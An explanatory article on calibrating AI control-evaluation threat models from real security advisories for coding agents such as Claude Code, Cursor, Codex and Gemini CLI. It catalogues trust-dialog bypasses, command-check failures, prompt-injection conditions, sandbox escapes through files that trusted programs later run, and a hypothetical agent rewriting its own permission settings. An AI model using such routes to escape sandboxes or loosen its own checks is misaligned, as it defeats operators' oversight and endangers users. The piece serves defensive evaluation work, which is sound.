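# Using real security advisories for AI tools to calibrate control evaluation threat models

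## Security advisories, AI agents and control evaluations

A security advisory is a published notice about a flaw in a software product that gives the severity, the affected versions and usually the fix. Software makers have issued advisories for decades, and the makers of AI agents (language models with tools, able to act on a computer) now issue them too. A control evaluation tests whether the safety measures around an AI would hold if the AI were deliberately working against its operators. People or other models play the hostile AI, and the evaluators must decide what those players may know and do, a choice that heavily affects the outcome. Although advisories weren't written to inform that choice, they are an obvious source of guidance because they record what has gone wrong in agents that people use.

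### One flaw, from discovery to severity score

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It can connect to outside programs that give the agent extra tools, and a configuration file lists those programs. In July 2025 Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, told Cursor's developers about a flaw in how the editor handled approvals. Once the user had approved an entry in the file, the editor kept trusting it even if someone later changed it. Cursor's developers acknowledged in an advisory, quoted in The Hacker News article *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), that an attacker able to edit the file, in a shared project or on the user's own machine, could run code on that machine and keep doing so.

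The finder of a flaw decides whether to report it and to whom. Check Point reported this one privately on July 16. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates such reports, gives the vendor the role of checking the report, prioritising it and preparing a patch, sometimes with a coordinator as go-between. The reporter's role is then to confirm that the patch works. Cursor released its patched version, 1.3, on July 29. Any edit to an approved entry, even adding a single space, now triggers a new approval request, Cyber Security News reported. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but Check Point confirmed through its own testing that the version included the fix.

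Someone must first agree that the behavior is a flaw. The CVE Program, which runs the worldwide list of publicly disclosed software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), other participants should normally accept a vendor's finding that a flaw exists. Cases are harder when the product does what its maker intended. Vulners, a vulnerability database, lists a 2026 entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that the assigning organization later withdrew. The organization classed the behavior as intended because the product's help text already warned users to use the mode in question only in trusted directories, but an evaluator might well care about the behavior anyway.

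Cursor published its advisory through GitHub, the site where many software projects keep their code. According to GitHub's *Repository security advisories*, a project's maintainers usually open a private draft, fix the flaw in a private copy of the code, and publish once a patch is ready. Each advisory gets an identifier that begins with GHSA. The maintainers decide when to publish and how to word the notice, and they can publish without requesting a number from CVE, the worldwide list of vulnerabilities.

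That number is called the CVE number, after the list's full name, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The non-profit corporation MITRE has maintained the list since 1999 with sponsorship from the US government, according to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Authorized organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities, rather than MITRE itself, assign most of the numbers. The authority whose remit best fits the flaw gets the first opportunity, and that authority is often the vendor. If it declines to number a publicly disclosed flaw, or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must judge whether the flaw is real and, if so, direct another authority to assign the number.

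GitHub was the numbering authority for Cursor. GCVE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), a copy of the official entry, shows that GitHub reserved the number on July 16, the day Check Point reported the flaw, and published the entry on August 1. Check Point published its own account on August 5. According to the security company Tenable, nobody had exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

Once a project's maintainers have requested a CVE number, they have limited power over its assignment and cannot contest it merely because they dislike the severity rating, as GitHub explained in *Why you shouldn't fear requesting a CVE for your open source project* (2022). A vendor that is itself a numbering authority has more say. OpenAI (2025) assigns numbers to exploitable and important flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its own servers, and it excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts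 that get a model to break its own rules. Anthropic became a numbering authority on July 28, 2026 (Callahan, 2026). GitHub cannot assign numbers to projects that another authority covers, so the two companies now decide first whether flaws in their own coding agents get numbers.

The entry also has two labels, one of which comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software weakness types. Every CVE entry must give the type or cause of the flaw, and the rules recommend using CWE for this. GitHub filed the Cursor flaw under CWE-78, according to the copy of the entry in Intruder's *CVE-2025-54136*. CWE-78 covers command injection, in which a program passes text to the operating system without neutralizing the parts that the system will treat as commands. The label is an odd fit because the Cursor flaw was that an approval stayed valid after the approved item had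 changed.

The other label is a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scorers rate separate components of a flaw, including how complicated the attack is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, whether a user has to do something, and how much damage follows. A formula turns the ratings into one number. Scorers disagree on the Cursor flaw, which Tenable and The Hacker News give 7.2, while Intruder lists 8.8 for the same flaw and fix.

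NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, used to add its own severity score to every entry. It stopped doing so routinely on April 15, 2026, and now fully analyzes only the entries it ranks as priorities (NIST, 2026). Many newer entries will therefore have only the severity score and weakness label that the numbering authority chose.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read and edit code and run commands on a computer. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes it input, runs its tool calls and applies permissions.

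Suppose a user asks the agent to repair a failing test. The harness sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a proposed tool call, such as opening a file. The harness checks the proposal against its permission settings, then runs it, refuses it or asks the user for approval. Many harnesses keep an allowlist, a list of commands, senders or addresses that they accept without asking, because users who have to approve every trivial step soon stop reading the requests. The call may run inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to limit what a program can read, change or contact. The harness returns the result to the model, which proposes the next call, and the cycle repeats until the job is done.

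An agent can use tools that did not come with it. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an AI application through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. A server might let an agent search a company's bug tracker or query a database, for example. The servers often come from people who had no part in building the agent. The configuration file in the Cursor case was a list of these servers. An agent framework, such as OpenClaw or Langflow, is software for building or running AI agents. It provides a harness, or the parts for one, to people who do not want to write their own.

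The model receives the user's request, file contents and tool output as one stream of text. This allows prompt injection, where an outsider puts instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page or a code comment, and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

A flaw in Claude Code, recorded in the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), involved most of these parts at once. The harness was supposed to ask the user before the agent read a file and sent its contents over the network, but its allowlist of safe commands was too broad, so the agent could do both without the user's approval. The design relied on the false assumption that every command on the list was harmless however the agent used it. Exploiting the flaw reliably required a prompt injection through untrusted content in the text the model was reading. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.4.

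NVD's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) shows that GitHub also labelled this flaw CWE-78. However, a shorter allowlist would not have protected Cursor's users, and renewed approval of edited configurations would not have protected Claude Code's. Sorting advisories by weakness label alone would group the two flaws together. Sorting by the failed assumption is more useful for deciding what a hostile agent might be able to do, but that assumption usually has to come from the advisory's prose.

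### What a control evaluation measures

*Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes control evaluations as meant to produce evidence that a model could not cause catastrophic harm even if it were scheming to do so. These evaluations assume hostile intent, and whether a particular model has it is a question for other kinds of research.

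One side, the blue team, sets the safety measures. The other, the red team, plays the hostile AI and tries to bring about an outcome that the measures should prevent. Behind the exercise stands a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and what must be protected. CeSIA's *Control Evaluations*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes the result as a probability: given a model that is trying its hardest to cause harm, how likely is it to succeed? Written out with its conditions, the quantity is

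P(unacceptable outcome | hostile AI, safety measures M, affordances A)

where an affordance is something the red team is permitted to know, use or do. It is easy to quote the probability and forget the A.

Red teams usually get advantages that a deployed AI under suspicion would hardly have. They may know all the safety measures, spend weeks on a plan and learn from failed attempts. CeSIA explains that the aim is to find an upper bound on what a real scheming model could achieve, but researchers disagree about how far such worst-case assumptions should go.

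A single affordance given to the red team can change the result of a control evaluation enough to affect a deployment decision. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a coding agent to maintain its appointment software. In the threat model, the agent is the attacker and the patient register is the asset to protect. The safety measures are permission settings in the harness and a person who reviews the agent's work. Suppose a red team allowed only to read the permission settings reaches the register in 3 of 100 attempts, while one also allowed to change them reaches it in 45, with everything else the same. An administrator would probably approve the deployment after seeing the first result but not the second.

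The two figures do not conflict because they measure different things. Giving a competent red team an extra affordance cannot weaken it, since the team can ignore the affordance. A good result against a red team with more affordances therefore also covers cases where the agent has fewer. But if the real agent can do more than the red team could, a good result is weak evidence. Before relying on the 3, the hospital needs to know whether a deployed agent could change its own permission settings.

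### What an advisory could contribute

Cursor, a popular product, once allowed a configuration to be changed after approval without requiring new approval. The hospital's problem is similar, but the attacker in Cursor's advisory was a person with access to the files, and the patch closed the gap. Whether evaluators can use flaws found in real products to judge which affordances are realistic depends on which of three things they want from an advisory.

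Evaluators may want to know only that a kind of flaw exists. Advisories are strong evidence for this, since nobody can dismiss an affordance as pure invention when a vendor has confirmed the corresponding flaw and shipped a fix. One case is enough, provided the evaluators remember that it belongs to particular versions of a particular product.

CVE counts are a less reliable guide to how common a kind of flaw is, because the number published depends on how many people are looking. NIST counted 263% more submissions in 2025 than in 2020, and Epoch AI (2026) found that the number of high- and critical-severity entries in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. That jump followed efforts by Anthropic and OpenAI to find flaws with their newest models, so it probably reflects more searching rather than a sudden decline in software quality. The counts also depend on how CVE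 numbers are assigned. Products that share the same faulty code share one number, while flaws that a developer could fix separately normally get a number each, so ten entries may describe one badly written component and a single entry may cover dozens of products. Calculating a rate would also require data that the counts don't include, such as the number of installations or the hours that agents ran without trouble, and any rate would be less reliable still because some flaws are never disclosed.

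The third thing is difficulty, and the components of a severity score are more informative about it than the total. GitHub gave the Claude Code flaw 7.1 under version 4.0 of the scoring system. The breakdown in vuln.today's *Claude Code CVE-2025-55284* (2025) lists an attack over the network, low complexity, no prior privileges and some involvement by the user. The CVE entry also includes an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated August 18, 2025, which recorded no exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack. These ratings give an evaluator some idea of how much effort the flaw required, but they describe an outsider who first had to get text in front of the model, which a hostile agent would not need to do.

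## The published advisories for Claude Code

Anthropic publishes its advisories for Claude Code on the project's GitHub page, anthropics/claude-code. On July 21, 2026, the page listed 30 of them, according to goard, a site that displays data from GitHub. The first dates from June 23, 2025 and the latest from June 25, 2026, an average of about one every twelve days. Anthropic rated 24 as high severity, four as moderate and two as low. All but one have a CVE number.

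The record has since grown, and RadicalNotion.AI's *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* counted 34 CVE entries in late November 2026. Both figures differ from the number of flaws people have found in Claude Code. Two of the advisories on GitHub concern Claude Desktop, an app with a graphical interface for running Claude Code. stack.watch's *Anthropic Claude Code*, a collection of CVE descriptions, includes three entries from April 2026 that are missing from Anthropic's page. Lutra Security's *Anthropic Claude Code & Agent SDK OS Command Injection via Authentication Helper* (2026) shows that the security company VulnCheck assigned the CVE number for at least one of them. Anthropic also keeps its kit for building agents in a separate repository, so a count limited to Claude Code's page leaves out flaws such as the one in Security NEXT's *「Claude Agent SDK」に引数注入の脆弱性* (2026). General databases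 can inflate a count with duplicates. The description in GitLab's *GHSA-9f65-56v6-gxw7* (2025) consists only of a note that the entry duplicates another.

Sorted by what failed, the 30 advisories on GitHub form six groups.

| What failed | Advisories | The assumption that proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The check on whether the user trusts a project | 8 | Nothing in a project takes effect until the user has knowingly agreed |
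| The check on what a command would do | 9 | The harness can tell from a command's text what the command will do |
| The sandbox | 3 | Restricted commands cannot influence anything outside the sandbox |
| Rules on which files the agent may open | 3 | A file's path shows which file the agent will reach |
| Rules on which websites need no approval | 2 | An address that looks approved is safe to contact |
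| Protection from other users, networks and web pages | 5 | Nobody else can reach the files and connections that the software uses |

Some advisories could go in more than one group. The overly broad allowlist, for example, is listed with the command-check flaws, although the harness read the commands correctly and allowed too many of them. Grouping by the official weakness labels would produce a very different table. On stack.watch, the nine command-check flaws have five different labels, and one of them, code injection, also covers three of the trust flaws.

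### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

When a user starts Claude Code in a new folder, it asks whether they trust the files there. A project can include its own settings file, which teams use to share a configuration. These settings can make Claude Code start MCP servers or run hooks, which are commands that execute automatically at certain points. A stranger could therefore use a project's settings to run code on the user's machine, and the trust question gives the user a chance to refuse.

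One advisory in this group is about the wording of the question, which originally did not make clear that agreeing would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without asking again, according to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6*. Anthropic rewrote the warning in version 1.0.87, released in September 2025. This is the advisory without a CVE number, although Anthropic rated its severity high.

Check Point Research had reported the unclear wording. Its researchers thought the new warning would make it much harder to persuade users to accept a malicious project, so they looked for another way to run code and found CVE-2025-59536. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes a bug in the trust dialog that meant Claude Code could execute code from a project before the user had accepted, so the dialog did not protect against that code. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 1.0.111.

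An attacker could exploit CVE-2026-21852 without running any of the project's code. Before showing the trust question, the harness read the project's settings, including the one that determines which server receives its requests to the model, and began sending requests. A hostile project could redirect those requests to its author's server. The requests could include the user's API key, the credential that gives a program access to a paid service, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026). This start-up sequence was safe only if the user had chosen the server. The Hacker News (2026) dates the fix, version 2.0.65, to January 2026.

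In CVE-2026-33068, a project could prevent the trust dialog from appearing. The harness has several permission modes, which determine how often it asks for approval. It read the mode from its settings files, one of which belonged to the project, before deciding whether to show the dialog. If the project selected the most permissive mode, the harness silently skipped the dialog, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) explains. MITRE's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) labels the weakness "reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision", which fits well. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.53.

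The descriptions of these three flaws include the fixed version but not how Anthropic changed the code. All three imply the same remedy, that a project's settings must not take effect until the user has agreed to trust the project.

Anthropic had to apply that remedy repeatedly. Three more advisories from September and November 2025 involve other material that took effect too early, namely package-manager plugins (two advisories) and an email address in the configuration of Git, the version-control program. In a later flaw, CVE-2026-40068, the harness relied on a file inside the project to determine whether the user had already trusted the folder, so a project could claim the trust that the user had given to a different folder. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), the flaw affected versions 2.1.63 through 2.1.83, so it first appeared ten versions after Anthropic fixed the permission-mode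 flaw. A fix for one trust flaw is therefore weak evidence that the next version has no trust flaws.

The mistake is also older than coding agents. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* compares one of the Claude Code flaws to very similar flaws, with CVE numbers from 2021 and 2022, in Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains editors. Cursor's approval flaw is similar, because the user's consent there also did not cover what the program went on to do.

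### Commands that did more than the check expected

Before running a command, the harness checks the command's text to assess whether it only reads or also changes something, and whether it stays within the project. This is difficult because shell commands can combine in many ways, and a single option can turn a command that reads into one that writes.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026) describes a failed command check in Claude Code. The "accept edits" feature lets the agent change files without asking each time, but limits on where it could write were supposed to remain in force. These limits depended on the harness recognising every command that writes to a file. The check misjudged a combination of two common text tools and let through commands that wrote outside the project or into the folder where Claude Code keeps its own settings. Anthropic corrected the check in version 2.0.55.

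Version 2.0.31 had already corrected an error in the handling of one of those tools, and version 2.0.57 closed another route into the settings folder. The nine fixes in this group run from version 1.0.4 to version 2.0.74, and they seem to repair individual misreadings without changing the underlying method. The list has no advisories of this kind after February 6, 2026, which could mean that the checks improved or that researchers turned to other parts of the product. Claude Code also changed how it approves commands. By mid-August 2026 its default was an "auto mode" in which a classifier decides what to approve, according to the series *Claude Code modes, permissions, and settings* on the developer blog rulestack (2026). The older advisories may therefore poorly predict how the current version treats a given command.

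The advisories are relevant to the hospital example, where the administrator needed to know whether a deployed agent could change its own permission settings. In versions of Claude Code before 2.0.55, with "accept edits" switched on, a command could write to the folder that holds those settings. An evaluator who gives a red team this ability can cite a documented precedent.

### A sandbox that did not protect a missing file

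A sandbox limits what commands can reach, so it doesn't have to interpret their text. Claude Code's sandbox let commands write in the settings folder but made certain files there read-only. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) explains that the sandbox failed to protect the main settings file if that file did not exist when Claude Code started. Code inside the sandbox could then create the file and add hooks to it, and the harness would run those hooks outside the sandbox, with the user's privileges, the next time the user started Claude Code. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2.

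The restricted code left something behind for a trusted program to pick up later, without breaking through the sandbox itself. CVE-2026-39861 was similar. Sandboxed commands could create a link to a location outside the project, and Claude Code's own file tool, which runs outside the sandbox, would follow the link and write there without asking the user. NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail* explains that neither the sandboxed commands nor the file tool could write outside the project alone, but together they could. Anthropic fixed that flaw in version 2.1.64. In November 2026 rulestack described CVE-2026-88968, in which sandboxed code on a Mac could again redirect an edit outside the project. Version 2.1.251 fixed it. A red team that tested only the sandbox would probably miss all three flaws, since each depends on what the rest of the harness does with files that the sandboxed code has touched.

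Other sandbox flaws never appeared on Anthropic's list. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two in the part of the sandbox that limits network connections. Because of one, CVE-2025-66479, a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allowed all of it. The researcher Aonan Guan found the other and says Anthropic patched it without announcing it.

### What the advisories say an attacker needs

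Many of the advisories end their description with a condition for exploiting the flaw. The most common is "the ability to add untrusted content into a Claude Code context window" (the text the model is reading). Nine of the descriptions on stack.watch include it, and seven of those concern command checks. An outsider could meet this condition through prompt injection. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025), which describes a command-check flaw that NVIDIA's AI Red Team reported, uses the standard wording.

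For trust flaws, the victim has to open the wrong project. CVE-2025-59536 required "a user to start Claude Code in an untrusted directory". Developers often download other people's code to try it, so this condition isn't hard to meet. CVE-2026-40068 was harder to exploit because the attacker also had to "know or guess a path the victim had already trusted", according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026). A sandbox flaw from June 2026 combined the two common conditions. The user had to download a malicious project that contained a prompt injection and then run Claude Code on it, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026).

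Several conditions have little to do with AI. In GitLab's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026), the attacker is another user of the same computer, who could read a response that Claude Code had saved in a predictable place. Two other advisories involve a local user, one involves someone who can intercept network traffic, and one involves a malicious web page that the victim visits.

Exploiting CVE-2026-25723 required "the ability to execute commands through Claude Code" with "accept edits" switched on. CVE-2026-25725 required malicious code already inside the sandbox. Neither description covers how the attacker would get that ability or how the code got there.

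Two advisories describe flaws that an agent could have exploited without an outsider's help, yet they are the only two on the list with a low rating. A user can write a deny rule that forbids Claude Code to open a particular file, but the harness failed to apply the rule when the agent reached the file through a link. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.120 and fixed much the same failure again in version 2.1.7. Deny rules still had gaps in October 2026, when rulestack tried eleven ways of reaching a file despite such a rule and four worked.

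### What a single entry records

A typical advisory gives the affected and fixed versions, the severity, a weakness label, the dates and a paragraph of description. It usually credits the finder by name or by username on HackerOne, a service for reporting flaws. The CVE entry does not always include this credit. GitLab's copy of the advisory for CVE-2025-59536 credits a specific HackerOne user, but the discovery field in MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) is "unknown".

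The dates are when Anthropic published each advisory, which can be long after the fix. Version 1.0.111, from October 2025, also corrected a flaw in how Claude Code recognised trusted websites, but Anthropic did not publish the advisory until February 2026. A timeline based on the listed dates would place that fix about four months late.

The advisories mostly leave out the information an evaluator would want about effort, such as how many hours the finder spent, how many attempts failed and how often the finished attack worked. The standard condition begins with the word "reliably", which suggests that attacks sometimes failed, but the advisories give no success rate. The finders' own write-ups are often a better source. Check Point's, for example, at least gives the order in which its researchers tried things.

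There is also little information on actual exploitation. CISA marked CVE-2025-59536 as having no known exploitation, but it did so on the day of publication, when there had been almost no time for reports to come in. It added a similar note to MITRE's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) four days after the advisory. RadicalNotion.AI found that none of its 34 entries were in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws and that three had public exploit code. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-25725* gives a near-zero chance that attackers will exploit the sandbox flaw, but this is a statistical forecast and doesn't include observations of what attackers did.

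### Different scores for the same flaw

GitHub's score for CVE-2026-25723 is 7.7, according to OSV's *GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws. NVD's is 6.5, according to Intruder, and GitLab lists 8.8. Some of the difference comes from the scoring system, since GitHub used version 4.0 of CVSS and NVD used version 3.1. But the scorers also disagreed about the damage. GitHub rated the possible harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high in all three cases. NVD arrived at an impact of 3.6. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, version 3.1 calculates impact as

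6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

where C, I and A stand for the three kinds of harm, and each is 0.56 if high, 0.22 if low and 0 if absent. One high rating and two absent ones give 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.6. NVD apparently counted only the unauthorised writing of files, while GitHub also counted what an attacker could do afterwards.

The gap is just as wide for some other flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) lists a score of 7.7, while CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33068*, from Croatia's national computer emergency response team, lists 8.8. The Hacker News gives CVE-2026-21852 a 5.3, but Action1's *CVE-2026-21852* shows 7.5 at the top of its page and does not identify the scorer. For the link flaw in the sandbox, Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-39861* lists the maximum of 10.0 under version 3, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists only "high"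 under version 4.0, which means 8.9 at most. The scores for CVE-2025-59536, by contrast, are almost identical, with INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) listing 8.7 under version 4.0 and 8.8 under version 3.

Identical scores can also obscure differences in what an attack requires. CVE-2026-25723 and CVE-2026-33068 both score 7.7 under CVSS 4.0, with the same rating on every component. But exploiting CVE-2026-25723 required "accept edits" and the ability to run commands through the agent, while exploiting CVE-2026-33068 required a user to open a hostile project.

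## The same kinds of flaw reported to several coding-agent makers

Anthropic's list covers only its own products and depends on what the company chooses to publish. In 2026, several research teams looked for the same mistakes in competing coding agents and reported them to each maker. The makers' answers help separate how common a mistake is from how readily a vendor gives it a CVE number.

### 81 reports and 17 CVE numbers

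*Bad Vibes*, a talk at the 2026 Black Hat Asia security conference by Ashkenazi and Tsukerman of the security company Palo Alto Networks, presented the largest of these collections. The researchers sorted their reports into three classes. The first is command injection, where the agent runs a command that the harness should have stopped. They made 26 such reports about 16 products, which led to seven CVE numbers. At the time, only two of the seven had published entries, both for Claude Code. The other five were "reserved", meaning that an authority had set the number aside but not yet published an entry.

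Another 42 reports, with nine CVE numbers, concerned agents that could change files they should not have been able to. The last 13, with one CVE number, concerned sandbox escapes. The slide on file access gives a total of 43, but its rows add up to 42. The 43 is probably a mistake, since the rows of all three tables add up to 81, the number at which the researchers say they stopped counting. They mention 18 CVE numbers in all, one more than the tables contain.

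| Maker | Command-injection reports | CVE numbers for these | Reports in all three classes | CVE numbers for these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Code) | 4 | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| Cursor | 3 | 0 | 13 | 3 |
| Google (Gemini CLI, Antigravity) | 2 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| OpenAI (Codex) | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| AWS (Kiro) | 4 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Microsoft and GitHub (four products) | 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Makers of twelve other products | 10 | 5 | 18 | 8 |
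| Total | 26 | 7 | 81 | 17 |

Google, OpenAI and AWS received 30 reports in total, none of which had a CVE number. The twelve products in the last row, such as Cline and Roo Code, had eight CVE numbers for 18 reports, and all eight were still reserved. A reader who judged safety by CVE counts would rank Codex above Cline. The researchers warn against this because they think an agent with few CVE numbers probably still has vulnerabilities. They say that most of the large vendors fixed flaws quickly but were slow to assign numbers. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor also paid the researchers about $50,000 in bounties, which suggests that these companies found the reports valuable.

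These yields are rough, because vendors may have assigned more CVE numbers since. They also vary between research projects, so no fixed multiplier can convert a count of CVE numbers into a count of flaws. BeyondMachines, a security news site, describes a six-month investigation by Ari Marzouk that found over 30 flaws in more than ten products, including Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and led to 24 CVE numbers.

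The talk is more useful for showing how the mistakes recur, as in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. A bug made its harness always use a different command shell from the one its check was designed for, and fall back on comparing only the start of a command with the allowlist. After Google's first fix, the check split the text into separate commands and compared each one. But the intended shell is a full programming language, and it can run code that the check did not count as a command. Both versions depended on the check and the shell parsing the text the same way.

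The file-access flaws had a similar cause. Many harnesses protected sensitive files by name, but the operating system accepted several names for the same file. In Claude Code, the restrictions on protected files did not cover commands that move or copy them.

For the sandbox reports, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman assumed an attacker who could already run any code inside the sandbox. Most flaws in the other two classes were also sandbox escapes, because the sandbox covered only the tool that runs commands, and commands on the allowlist usually ran outside it.

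### Files that a sandboxed agent left for other programs

In July 2026, Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI agents, published seven findings about sandboxes in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) explains that the agent rarely had to break the sandbox. It usually only had to write something that a trusted program outside would later run, load or treat as safe. The Claude Code flaw with the missing settings file worked in much the same way.

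| What the design overlooked | Product | Vendor's response by July 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System features missing from the sandbox's list of forbidden operations | Antigravity | Google accepted the report but lowered its rating |
| A privileged background program that the agent could contact | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Cursor released a fix and an advisory; the other two makers did not class it as a vulnerability |
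| A Python interpreter inside the project, which an editor extension ran | Cursor | Fix and advisory |
| Git settings in a folder with an unusual name | Cursor | Fix in version 3.0.0, CVE number pending |
| Options that change what a supposedly read-only Git command does | Codex | Fix in version 0.95.0, bounty for a high-severity flaw, CVE number pending |
| A file of hooks inside the project | Cursor | Fix in version 3.0.0, CVE-2026-48124 |
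| A task file that the editor later ran by itself | Antigravity | Google accepted the report but lowered its rating |

Cohen and colleagues group the findings into four kinds of failure. A sandbox that allows everything except a list of forbidden operations will miss some dangerous ones. Project settings are often executable code. An allowlist that checks only a command's name ignores what its options do. A sandbox around the agent does not restrict privileged programs elsewhere on the machine. Four of the seven findings involve project files that another program executes or reads settings from, so an evaluator assessing what a sandboxed agent can affect has to examine every program that reads the project.

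Summaries of such findings can get the patch status wrong. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors had released patches while Google had downgraded its two findings. But the four products come from only three companies, including Google, so there are only two other vendors. Pillar's own summary marks the finding about the background program as fixed for all three products, although the advisory it cites is Cursor's alone.

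### Git settings that named a program to run

On September 1, 2026, Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws in seven command-line agents, all with the same cause. A project's Git settings can name a program that Git runs to find out which files have changed. The agents request this information from Git in the background, often as they start, so they ran whatever program the project named, outside the sandbox and without the user's approval, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). The agents' makers had treated checking a project's state as harmless.

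The attack works only if the project arrives as ordinary files with Git's hidden folder intact, for example in a shared archive or on a USB stick, because a normal download through Git does not copy these settings.

Manifold tested the agents again on the day of disclosure. The flaws in Codex, Cursor and the open-source agent goose had been fixed, as had one of the two routes in Claude Code. The other route still worked in Claude Code version 2.1.252, and the flaws in Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build remained. According to the software vendor Hyrax, Alibaba, which makes Qwen Code, had accepted the report but not yet fixed the flaw.

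OpenAI published three CVE entries for the flaw in Codex on the same day and credited three unrelated research groups. The groups evidently found the same mistake independently, so it can't have been very hard to find. The entries show that OpenAI does assign CVE numbers to flaws in Codex, despite the zero in the Black Hat tables.

The mistake came back in Claude Code. Sonar had reported a version of it, and from version 2.0.34 (November 2025), Claude Code no longer made the background request before the user agreed to trust the project. Manifold found the same start-up behavior in version 2.1.193 (June 2026), and Anthropic had removed it again by version 2.1.196.

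The choice of fix matters too. grith, a company that sells a security layer for coding agents, tested two protections against the Git attack. A safeguard that Git introduced in 2022 did not stop it, but clearing the dangerous setting every time the harness calls Git did. According to grith, Claude Code now clears the setting on every call.

### Plugins that nobody checked after download

Plugins add functions to a coding agent, and users install them from online marketplaces. A marketplace can pin a plugin by recording an identifier for the exact version reviewed, to stop the plugin's author from changing the code afterward. The security company AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but didn't check that they had received it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, from September 17, 2026, explains that whoever controlled the plugin's repository could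 substitute other code while the installation still looked correct.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything once the plugin is installed. The attacker needs control of the repository, though this is plausible. AIR had earlier described the hijacking of 925 agent add-ons through their repositories, which affected 134,000 agents. AIR sells its own marketplace, which it says the flaw did not affect, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

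The fix is to compare the downloaded code with the pin and stop if they differ, which takes one line of code according to Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026). AIR argues that only the agents' makers can fully restore the protection, because the agent interprets the pin. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Four days after the disclosure, Constantin reported that Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot and that Google would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. On October 6, Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) gave the same version numbers for Claude Code and Codex and still described the repair as incomplete.

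Anthropic must have released its fix, in Claude Code 2.1.179, at least twelve weeks before AIR published anything, because the later version 2.1.193 came out on June 25. During that time, an evaluator relying on public sources would not have known about a flaw that Anthropic had already fixed and at least two competitors still had.

### Why vendors disagree about what counts as a flaw

Vendors often agree with researchers about what the software does but disagree about who is responsible for the result. Cursor changed its position on responsibility within a week.

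On February 19, 2026, Cato AI Labs, part of a network-security company, reported two flaws, which it calls DuneSlide, in Cursor's sandbox. In the first, the sandbox let a command write to its working folder, but the model could choose that folder. In the second, when the harness couldn't work out where a link led, it treated the link's own location as the destination. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that most agents handled such failures this way.

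Cursor rejected both reports on February 23 because, according to *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026), its threat model did not cover the misuse of MCP servers. This position is defensible, since users choose which servers to connect and a vendor cannot vouch for every outside program its customers install. Cato objected that the server itself can be legitimate. For instance, an official connection to a project-tracking service will pass on text that an outsider has written, and the agent may follow it.

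Cursor had already accepted that outsiders could turn its agent against the user. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), published ten days before the rejection, describes an earlier sandbox escape in Cursor by a "malicious agent (ie prompt injection)". The dispute was therefore about how the hostile text arrived. On February 26 Cato took the reports directly to Cursor's security team, which reopened them. Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0, released on April 2, and they received CVE numbers on June 5 with scores of 9.8 out of 10. If Cato had accepted the rejection, the public record might not include either flaw.

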